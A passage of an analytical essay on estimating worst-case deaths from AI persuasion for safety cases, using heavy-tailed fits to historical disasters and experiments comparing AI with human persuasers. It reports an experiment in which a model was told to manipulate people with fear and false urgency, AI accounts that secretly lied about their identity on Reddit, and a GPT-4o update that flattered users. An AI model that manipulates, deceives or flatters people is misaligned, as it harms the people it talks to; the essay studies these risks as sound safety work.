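With 20 past events, the next one has a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being the worst yet. The chance that at least one of the next five will be worse than all 20 is 20%, and for the next 20 it is 50%. Reducing the chance for a single event to 0.1%, the limit Clymer and colleagues use as an example, would take 999 past events.

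Because the formula holds for any distribution of sizes, it gives no information about how far an event will exceed the record. After a record of 918 deaths, the next record could be 919 or 9 million. A developer whose threshold is far above the record needs an assumption about the shape of the tail to get credit for that gap.

### Heavy tails and how to fit them

In *Pinker versus Taleb*, the economist Michael Spagat (2017) uses two bets to show why the shape of a distribution matters. He would stake all his wealth to win £100 if no student taller than 3 metres walks into his classroom next year, but he would not make the same bet that no war will kill 10 million people in the next ten years. Heights have a thin tail, so extreme values are practically impossible, whereas war deaths have a heavy tail, which means very large wars are rare but common enough to account for most of the deaths.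 The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle, while the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900.

Those two figures come from *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), which also offers an explanation. The paper models each year's battle deaths, from 1946 to 2008, as the previous year's multiplied by some factor. Tenfold or even hundredfold jumps were about as likely as falls of the same size, except that the largest civil wars tended to die down. Repeated multiplication can turn a small conflict into an enormous one, and models without it could not reproduce the largest wars.

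The Taiping army grew in the same way, about fiftyfold between early 1851 and 1852. Jonestown could not grow like this, so the two events may not belong to the same distribution.

The simplest heavy-tailed model is the power law. Above some minimum size *u*, the chance that an event exceeds *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*x*/*u*)^(−*α*).

With *α* = 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as common, and with *α* = 2 they are a hundredth as common. A smaller *α* means a heavier tail. If *α* is 2 or less, the variance is infinite. If *α* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, so the average of a growing sample keeps jumping upwards instead of settling. Many papers quote the exponent of the density, which is larger by 1, but the values below are all converted to *α*. Clauset and colleagues give an *α* of 0.53 for wars between states.

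The Hill estimator calculates *α* from the *k* events larger than *u*:

1/*α* = (1/*k*) × Σ ln(*xᵢ*/*u*).

In words, take the logarithm of each event's size relative to the threshold, average the logarithms, and invert the result.

The generalised Pareto distribution is more flexible. Among events larger than *u*, the chance of exceeding *x* is

P(*X* > *x* | *X* > *u*) = (1 + *ξ*(*x* − *u*)/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

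where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. If *ξ* is positive, the tail is heavy and behaves at large sizes like a power law with *α* = 1/*ξ*. If *ξ* is zero, the tail is exponential, and if it is negative, there is a largest possible event. A theorem justifies this choice, because above a high enough threshold the tails of a wide range of distributions come close to this form. But Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, point out that the theorem does not give the height of the threshold, and that estimating *ξ* and *σ* takes a lot of data above it.

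In *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025) fitted the distribution to 4,055 records of losses and deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the EU, where the top 5% of losses made up 64% of the total. If a loss as bad as the worst 1% occurs again, they give a 95% probability that it will be between about €5 billion and €37 billion, which is a sevenfold range even with this much data.

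### A fit by hand

The following fit shows how the method behaves on a short list of events and is not meant as an estimate of risk. It uses one death toll for each event: 918 at Jonestown, 334,300 in South Africa, 507,000 in Rwanda and 20 million in the Taiping Rebellion.

With Jonestown as the threshold, *u* is 918. The logarithms for the other three events are 5.90, 6.31 and 9.99, which average 7.40, so *α* is 1/7.40, or 0.135. This tail is implausibly heavy, since it implies that about 12% of events above the threshold would kill more than 8 billion people, roughly the world's population.

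Removing the Taiping Rebellion leaves two logarithms with an average of 6.11 and raises *α* to 0.164. The estimated chance that an event above the threshold kills more than 20 million people falls from 26% to 19%. The change is modest, even though the Taiping Rebellion is the deadliest event, because the gap in deaths between Jonestown and the other events has the most influence on both fits. The table shows the effect of leaving out Jonestown and using South Africa as the threshold.

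| Events above the threshold | Threshold *u* | *α* | Chance of exceeding ten times *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, Rwanda, Taiping | 918 | 0.135 | 73% |
| South Africa, Rwanda | 918 | 0.164 | 69% |
| Rwanda, Taiping | 334,300 | 0.444 | 36% |
| Rwanda | 334,300 | 2.40 | 0.4% |

With the higher threshold, removing the Taiping Rebellion multiplies *α* by more than five and cuts the chance in the last column by a factor of 90. A developer could therefore change the estimate greatly by choosing which events to keep. The statistical error is also large. Even if sizes follow a power law exactly, the 95% range for *α* is 0.03 to 0.33 in the first row and 0.06 to 8.9 in the last.

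The developer's argument would fail on the first two rows anyway. Suppose a model does only a thousandth of the harm of a human persuader, so *m* is 0.001. It crosses a threshold of 2,000 deaths whenever the human event would have killed more than 2 million. The estimated chance of that is 35% with the Taiping Rebellion included and 28% without it, both far above the 1 in 200 (0.5%) that the developer needed in the invented example of a one-year deployment with one event every five years.

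### Terrorist attacks as large as September 11

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a far better list, with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They asked whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, with 2,749 deaths in their data, was an outlier. The next largest attack, a set of truck bombs in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people.

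They removed the September 11 attack and modelled only attacks with at least 10 deaths, though one version estimated this cut-off instead of fixing it. They drew a random sample from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, refitted the tail to it and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths or more. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results, using the spread to show how much the answer depended on the particular attacks in the list.

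The power-law calculation can be done roughly by hand. *α* was about 1.4, and the tail contained about 994 attacks. The chance that a given attack in the tail reaches 2,749 deaths is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 0.00038. The chance that at least one of the 994 attacks does is 1 − (1 − 0.00038)^994, or about 32%, close to the 30% from the full procedure. Clauset and Woodard also tried two distributions whose tails eventually fall faster than a power law.

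| Tail model | Chance of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, cut-off of 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, estimated cut-off | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

They concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier. This is a problem for severity ceilings, because a ceiling based on the other attacks would be about 500 deaths, and even a fivefold safety margin would not have covered September 11.

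The journal published "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events" with six commentaries. In one, Reich and Porter (2013) refitted the same data with the generalised Pareto distribution. With a threshold of 10 deaths, which left 853 attacks, they estimated a 9% chance of an attack on the scale of September 11. The estimate fell to 1% with a threshold of 50 deaths (102 attacks) and to practically zero with a threshold of 100 (33 attacks). They doubted that all 853 attacks were comparable to September 11, much as ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to tropical storms.

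Mohler (2013) found a similar problem in attacks with explosives. Clauset and Woodard had put the chance of an explosives attack as deadly as September 11 at 37%. When Mohler fitted a separate exponent to the 43 deadliest bombings, the estimate dropped to about 4%. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the error ranges on simulated data where the true probability was known. In two of six set-ups, ranges that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% of the time in one and 71% in the other.

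In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended the power law, arguing that it was the only candidate with a published explanation of how terrorism would produce it and was less likely than flexible models to overfit a handful of attacks. But they accepted that there is no clear statistical way to choose between models that fit acceptably and disagree about the tail. Raising the threshold changes both the fit and the amount of data, which makes the results hard to compare.

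The power law is the better choice for a safety case because it is more cautious. Reich and Porter's highest threshold may fit the remaining attacks better, but a developer who relied on it would have assigned almost no probability to an event that happened.

### War deaths and the size of the world's population

A fit to a long list of events can also give an absurd result, as the hand fit did when it implied that one event in eight kills more people than exist. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 331 with more than 25,000 deaths and got a *ξ* of about 1.5, or an *α* of about 0.67, which implies an infinite average death toll.

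No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean has to be finite. Cirillo and Taleb built this limit into the fit by transforming each death toll *Y* into

*Z* = *L* − *M* ln((*M* − *Y*)/(*M* − *L*)),

where *L* is the smallest toll they consider and *M* is the world's population, 7.2 billion at the time. For tolls far below *M*, the transformation changes almost nothing. As *Y* approaches *M*, *Z* goes to infinity. They could therefore fit an unlimited heavy tail to *Z* and convert the result back into a distribution for *Y* that stops at 7.2 billion.

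When each toll is scaled up to today's population, a war that killed a tenth of humanity in the eighth century counts as 720 million deaths. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths on this scale, the average toll in the data was 17.7 million, while the mean of the fitted distribution was 36.9 million, more than twice as high. With other cut-offs, the ratio of the fitted mean to the sample average ranged from 1.85 to 2.88. The sample average is too low because much of the true mean comes from catastrophes so rare that 2,000 years of history contains few or none of them. A developer who averaged past disasters to estimate expected harm would underestimate it for the same reason.

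Cirillo writes in his part of the survey *Forecasting* (2020) that war deaths only appear to have an infinite mean, and that their actual mean is finite but hard to estimate.

Spagat objects that Cirillo and Taleb had refused, as of 2017, to share their data, so nobody else could check it. He thinks their approach requires a single process to have generated wars since Boudica's revolt against the Romans in AD 60, although they deny assuming one. He also argues that they were wrong to conclude there was no trend just because their tests did not reject a model without one. Spagat imagines a coin that lands heads 250 times in 500 tosses, then becomes biased and lands heads 35 times in the next 50. A test on all 550 tosses does not detect the bias, because most of the tosses were fair. Similarly, if the arrival of radio made persuasion more deadly, a test on a list of events going back to the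 Romans could miss the change.

Such questions are hard to settle with data on rare events. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) found the wars since 1823 consistent with an unchanging process, despite huge changes in population and technology. But Spagat quotes a calculation that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 150 years before anyone could reliably distinguish it from luck.

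White (2013), also commenting on Clauset and Woodard, gives a simpler example of forecasting from past records. Someone relying only on history in 1864 would have expected no assassinations of American presidents in the next 40 years, but there were three. Someone doing the same in 1902 would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

### Missing events and uncertain tolls

All of these methods assume that the list is a fair sample of what happened. A list of persuasion-driven events is far from a fair sample, because people remember the disasters that were large or strange. The four events in the hand fit are an extreme case, since each was chosen for being famous or instructive.

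Leaving out smaller events makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose historians had overlooked 20 events with 1,500 deaths each. Adding them to the first row of the hand fit would raise *α* from 0.135 to 0.72 and cut the chance that an event exceeds ten times the threshold from 73% to 19%. Most of this apparent reduction in risk isn't real, because there are still three events with hundreds of thousands of deaths. They are a smaller share of the list, but the overall rate of events is proportionally higher. A safety case needs the rate of events that large, which the missing small events hardly affect.

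Missing large events would matter much more. Cirillo and Taleb think it implausible that historians have overlooked a war with a million deaths, at least in Europe, Asia and Africa. They are probably right about wars. But South Africa's 334,300 deaths are known only from a calculation, and nobody knows how many other governments have let people die on bad advice without anyone estimating the deaths.

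A list of persuasion disasters also leaves out the persuaders who failed. Gill (2013) makes the same point about terrorism, where the data contain the attacks that took place but few of those that the attackers cancelled or the authorities stopped. Clauset and Woodard accept that their probabilities therefore depend on past efforts at prevention. The list can show how often disasters happen, but not how often an attempt leads to one. A developer therefore could not use it to find a human success rate to multiply by the number of attempts an AI might make. Using only the successes would greatly overstate that rate.

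Uncertainty in old death tolls has little effect on the estimated tail. Raising the Taiping toll from 20 million to 70 million lowers *α* in the first fit only from 0.135 to 0.128, because the estimator uses logarithms. Cirillo and Taleb found similar stability with their longer list. Switching between the lowest and highest estimates for each war barely changed *ξ*, and *ξ* stayed above 1 in more than 99% of trials in which they deleted up to a tenth of the conflicts at random. The higher Taiping toll does, however, make *H* 3.5 times as large.

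The boundaries of an event can matter as much as the number of events. Cirillo and Taleb warn that historians have grouped many separate wars under single names, such as the Mongol invasions, and Schoenberg (2013) notes that it can be very hard to decide where one terrorist event ends and the next begins. Splitting the Taiping Rebellion into 14 one-year events with equal deaths would reduce *H* from 20 million to 1.4 million without changing how many people died.

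### Worst-case bounds without a chosen distribution

Because the estimate depends so much on the formula for the tail, Lam and Mottet developed a method that does not need one. They assume only that the density curve is convex beyond some size *a*, meaning it falls less and less steeply, as it does in all the common distributions. They then search for the convex tail that gives the worst-case estimate.

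For the chance of exceeding a large size *x*, simple geometry gives the result. Let *β* be the share of events above *a*, let *η* be the height of the density curve at *a*, and let *ν* be its steepness there. The curve can never fall more steeply than *ν*, so it must enclose at least a triangle with area *η*²/(2*ν*) just beyond *a*. The rest of the probability could be anywhere further out, so the best guarantee is

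P(*X* > *x*) ≤ *β* − *η*²/(2*ν*).

The right-hand side does not contain *x*. If the curve near *a* resembles a power law with *α* = 1, the triangle's area is a quarter of *β*. So if 10% of past events were larger than *a*, the bound is 7.5%, whether *x* is twice *a* or a thousand times *a*.

Lam and Mottet concede that their bounds can be too pessimistic, and recommend them mainly for small samples, where some pessimism is unavoidable. The bound is nearly useless to a developer, because getting it down to 1 in 200 would require that no more than about one past event in 150 was larger than *a*, and nobody has a list of 150 comparable persuasion-driven events. As with the record-breaking formula, only data on more events can lower the bound.

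### Models of losses from AI

Two papers from 2025 model the losses from AI catastrophes directly, without any data on such catastrophes. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a system that is safe until some quantity, such as its computing power, passes a critical value, after which the harm jumps. If the harm grows as a power of the distance past that value, the tail of the losses depends on the tail of the quantity. Perrier shows that the losses can then follow a generalised Pareto distribution, but only if the quantity itself has a suitable heavy tail. The model therefore mostly replaces an assumption about the losses with one about their cause.

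Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, separate how often catastrophes happen from how bad they are. They start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss up to time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*),

where *N*(*t*) is the number of events so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. The estimated frequency is the number of events divided by the years of observation, and the estimated severity is the average loss per event. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss per year.

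This separation is useful for persuasion because either part can change without the other. It also shows how much uncertainty comes from each part. Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 between 2012 and 2021. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the three tail models gave 19% to 46%. Varying the number of attacks from 400 to 10,000 a year moved the power-law forecast alone from 12% to 94%. A developer who estimated the tail correctly could therefore still misjudge the risk badly by using the wrong number of events.

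Carpenter and colleagues also divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They warn against what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. They propose having one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. As a precedent, they cite an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to price a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium in Atlanta.

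An analyst who looks only at history will underestimate the expected loss from each imagined catastrophe by

(1 − *π*) × frequency × severity,

where *π* is the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. As an invented example, take a catastrophe that happens once a century and kills 100,000 people. If *π* is 0.3, the analyst's estimate is too low by 700 deaths a year.

The method would let a developer include events with no precedent, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. It estimates severity with a plain average, which Cirillo and Taleb found too low by a factor of roughly two to three for wars. It also assumes that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have never happened.

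## Adjusting human figures for the scale of AI

Even a perfect tail estimate would describe only human persuaders, so a developer has to multiply it by the scale multiplier *m* to get a figure for a model. The multiplier depends on how many people the AI reaches, how much one conversation changes a person, how often and how long people talk to it, and how similarly its copies act. Researchers have measured some of these factors, but others are still guesswork.

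### Small effects on 233 million people

Reach can matter more than persuasive force. The best measurement of this comes from a study that did not involve AI, *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024), which estimated how much links on Facebook discouraged Americans from getting the COVID-19 vaccine.

They first ran experiments, with 18,725 people in all, to measure how reading vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 links on Facebook. Then, as MIT Sloan (2024) describes, they combined each link's predicted effect with the number of users who had seen it. The average change per user is

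Σ *vⱼeⱼ* / *N*,

where *vⱼ* is the number of users who saw link *j*, *eⱼ* is its predicted effect on someone who sees it, and *N* is the 233 million US users.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. A flagged link lowered intention more per view, but few people saw one. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, more than 50 million users saw a single *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. That story had over six times as many views as all the flagged links together.

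A change of 2.28 points among 233 million people is about 5.3 million. The published estimate is that there would have been about 3 million more vaccinations without the unflagged links. It is presumably lower because intentions don't always turn into actions. Allen calls the estimate a back-of-the-envelope figure in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. It covers only links, so VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* treats it as a lower bound. But the effects of nearly all the links are predictions, and adding them up assumes that the tenth alarming story affects a reader as much as the first.

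Nobody has estimated how many of the 3 million people died for lack of the vaccine. If one in 1,000 did (an invented rate), the toll would be 3,000, above the 2,000-death threshold. No editor meant to harm anyone, and the most damaging stories were often accurate. A developer who tested a model only for flagrant falsehoods would miss this kind of harm.

### The parts of the multiplier

The breakdown of Jonestown into reach, compliance and lethality extends naturally to a comparison between an AI and a human:

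*m* = *r* × *e* × *n* × *k*.

Each factor compares the AI with the human persuader behind *H*, and a value of 1 means no difference. The factor *r* is the ratio of people reached, *e* is the ratio of the effects of one conversation, *n* adjusts for differences in the number and length of conversations, and *k* is the ratio of deaths per person persuaded.

Similarity between copies changes how the harm clusters, and therefore the chance of crossing a threshold, but it doesn't change the expected harm, so it isn't a factor in the product.

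Reach is the ratio that can most easily become enormous. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If talking to a model seriously harmed one user in a million, 1,200 people would be harmed. If those harms count as one incident, that is 24 times the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in the California and New York laws. If the same risk recurred every week, the yearly total would be about 62,000.

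No experiment could find a risk that small. If none of *N* people is harmed, the data rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/*N*. An experiment with 7,000 people and no serious harm would still be compatible with a rate of one in 2,300, which would mean more than 500,000 victims among 1.2 billion people. To keep the expected number of victims below 50, the developer would need a rate below one in 24 million, and showing that directly would take about 72 million participants.

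### AI against debaters and canvassers

The effect of one conversation is much easier to study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

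The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the policy topics, researched them for about eight hours on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last column in the table gives the value of *e* that each comparison implies.

| Human persuaders | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | AI's effect divided by humans' |
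|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

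Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims.

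In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was 3.2 times as large, but this ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The stakes were also tiny, and persuading someone to give away 21 pence of a windfall is very different from persuading them to drink poison.

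The relevant comparison for the severity bound is with experts, because *H* comes from the most harmful human persuaders on record. This comparison suggests an *e* between about 1.4 and 3. But everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger, while Jim Jones had known many of his followers for years. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

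### Manipulation in three domains

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether results like these carry over between topics and countries. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they ran nine studies using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements.

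About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the other half. They then measured whether participants changed their minds and whether participants would commit some of their own bonus to the choice.

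The model worked best on investments, less well on policy and worst on health. The version instructed not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views on supplements. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because *e* varies by topic and country, a developer can't measure it on British policy questions and then apply it to, for example, a health minister in South Africa.

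In most of the tests, the model also changed minds about equally often whether or not the researchers asked it to use manipulative tactics, even though asking raised the share of replies containing one from 8.8% to 30.3% in the policy conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change. A developer who makes a model less manipulative therefore does not necessarily make it less persuasive.

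These studies do not give a value for *e* on their own, because they compared the AI with cards rather than people. The funds and supplements were also fictitious, because the researchers could not ethically put anyone at real risk. Akbulut and colleagues add that studying one-to-one conversations only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

### Getting people to listen

AI seems to persuade much less outside the laboratory. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) placed current AI between a median human and a median professional. Linch accepts that models beat experts in experiments, but gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects. Linch is open that this is a judgement, and some of the evidence in the article suggests the opposite. When researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a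 Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, the accounts did better than about 98% of users. The same model had scored around the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test, in which contractors rated written arguments. The Reddit accounts lied freely about who they were, which most experiments do not allow.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet in key races Democrats beat their polls by around four points. This is weak evidence that AI persuasion has little effect, because an advertisement is not a conversation and polls can miss for many reasons. The paper's figures on chatbots are more useful. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. If everyone who replied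 had moved by 12.9 points, the AI's effect in the experiments, the average voter on the list would have moved by about 0.2 points.

Cost estimates give a similarly modest figure. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter won over, compared with $100 for traditional methods. On the same budget, an AI campaign would win over 1.3 to 2.1 times as many people as a traditional one. This figure is limited by people's attention, which cheaper text doesn't increase.

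A chatbot that people already use every day has no such problem. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, the same chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved answers to a yes-or-no policy question by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved them by 21 points.

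Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for most users, but bounding severity requires multiplying the small effect per user by the number of users. One percentage point of 1.2 billion users is 12 million people, and the unflagged Facebook links moved each user by only about two points.

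### Repeated conversations

The effect of a single conversation understates what a persuader can do over months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, found that even one conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a static AI-written message, and that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Suppose each conversation adds *s* points, and a fraction *f* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. Over many conversations the total approaches

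*s* + *sf* + *sf*² + … = *s*/(1 − *f*).

If each monthly conversation adds 12.9 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later, the total approaches 21.5 points, so *n* would be about 1.7 compared with a human who had only one conversation. With daily conversations and the same rate of fading, the total would exceed 400 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the effects must level off. Nobody knows where, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. Kalla's eight weeks of quiet argument suggest that incidental persuasion accumulates very little.

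The ratio also depends on the human case. Jones's followers lived with him and Hong's lived in his army, so a chatbot would need a great deal of someone's time to match those cases. In such comparisons, *n* could easily be below 1.

### A thousand copies of one persuader

Take 1,000 persuaders, each with a 0.1% chance of causing 100 deaths. The expected toll is

1,000 × 0.001 × 100 = 100 deaths.

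This holds whether they act independently or identically. If they act independently, as 1,000 unrelated people roughly would, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds and almost no chance that more than ten do. If they are perfect copies in the same situation, they all succeed or all fail, so there is a 99.9% chance of no deaths and a 0.1% chance of 100,000.

Real copies fall in between because they share their training but talk to different people about different things. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that raises each copy's chance of success to 5%. Without the flaw, the chance is about 0.05%, which keeps the average at 0.1%. The table gives the chance that the total toll exceeds each threshold.

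| Deaths | Independent | Shared flaw | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 63% | 40% | 0.1% |
| More than 200 | 8% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| More than 2,000 | under 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% | 0.1% |

Similarity therefore helps a developer with a low threshold but hurts one with a high threshold. At a threshold of 50 deaths, identical copies look much safer than independent ones, because almost all of their risk comes from one very unlikely disaster. At a threshold of 2,000, independent copies are practically safe and identical ones only just meet Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% limit. The shared flaw is ten times worse than perfect similarity at that higher threshold, because it is more likely than a universal success and a few dozen successes are enough to cross the threshold.

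There is good evidence that copies of a model can share a flaw. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release, and everyone who received the update got the same new behaviour.

All copies of a model also share its good behaviour. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked several models to argue for conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused. Such refusals protect every user until someone finds a way around them that also works on every copy.

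Human persuasion can be correlated too. RTLM sent the same broadcasts to all of its listeners in Rwanda, so its toll already includes the effect of one message reaching many people. A developer who starts from RTLM's toll and then adds a correction for identical copies would count part of that effect twice, which would not happen if the baseline were a single swindler or preacher.

### Deaths and crises linked to chatbots

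The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the evidence on the real rate is poor. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so those rates meant roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. With 1.2 billion users, the same rates would mean 1.8 million and 840,000.

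These figures describe people in distress who use ChatGPT, and do not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. Any group of a billion people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some may turn to a chatbot because they already feel desperate. Some may have found it helpful. The figures show how many vulnerable people one model talks to in a week, which matters if a flaw makes all its copies respond badly.

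The best-known deaths are the subject of lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company later agreed to settle, which ended the case without a finding on cause. As with *D*₀ in Rwanda, the difficulty is the counterfactual, because chat logs can show what a model wrote but not whether the person would have lived without it.

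Evidence of association is stronger than an allegation, but it doesn't establish cause. In a four-week trial of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025, the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

A medical case comes closer to establishing a cause. In 2025 doctors in the United States described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. Bromide poisoning explains the symptoms, but what ChatGPT told him is uncertain because the doctors never saw his chat log. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, its answer mentioned bromide.

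Only randomised experiments establish cause with much confidence, and so far they have done so for effects on opinions, petition signing and small donations. The evidence is therefore strongest for harms far below any threshold and weakest for deaths. Counting lawsuits does not give reliable evidence about deaths, because a case comes to light only if relatives find the chats and decide to sue. The cautious choice in a safety case is to include the alleged deaths in the estimate until another explanation is found, but they do not provide a reliable rate to multiply by 1.2 billion.

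### What could bring the multiplier down

A developer would have little evidence for arguing that people distrust machines. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants talked to an AI about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. People might be warier when more is at stake. Training may also help; *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson did.

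Competing messages look more promising. In experiments by Costello and colleagues with 3,996 Americans, models that argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it, but a later correction reversed the effect. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. When participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, the conspiracy arguments had little effect on what they wrote. This is mildly reassuring, because person-to-person spread multiplied RTLM's influence on militias. But a correction only works if people hear it. Jones's followers in Guyana heard few outside voices, and the same may be true of someone who relies on one chatbot for companionship.

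Persuasive effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect faded more slowly than the one-month results would suggest. If 40% of it survived each month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but 14% remained. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

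But fading does not necessarily lower *m*, because *m* is a ratio. The human persuaders' effect faded faster, from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the AI's relative advantage may have grown. Distrust and competing messages also limited human persuaders, so *H* already reflects them. A developer can claim a reduction only for distrust or competing messages beyond what a human would have faced. Fading matters least when the harm is quick and irreversible, as when people are persuaded to drink poison, because the harm is done before the effect fades.

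The ability to withdraw a model is a more genuine difference between AI and human persuaders. A provider can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody had comparable control over Hong in China. OpenAI began to roll back the update that made GPT-4o flatter users within about three days of releasing it. If harm accumulated evenly over a one-year deployment, withdrawing the model after two weeks would reduce the total by a factor of 26.

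That factor depends on someone noticing the problem. Users could see the flattery, but an average shift of one point over eight weeks would be almost impossible to notice without a controlled experiment. Delayed harm could also continue after a model is withdrawn, as it did after South Africa's drug policy ended. Providers can't recall a model once they have published its weights. Users may also resist a withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

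### Multiplying the highest values

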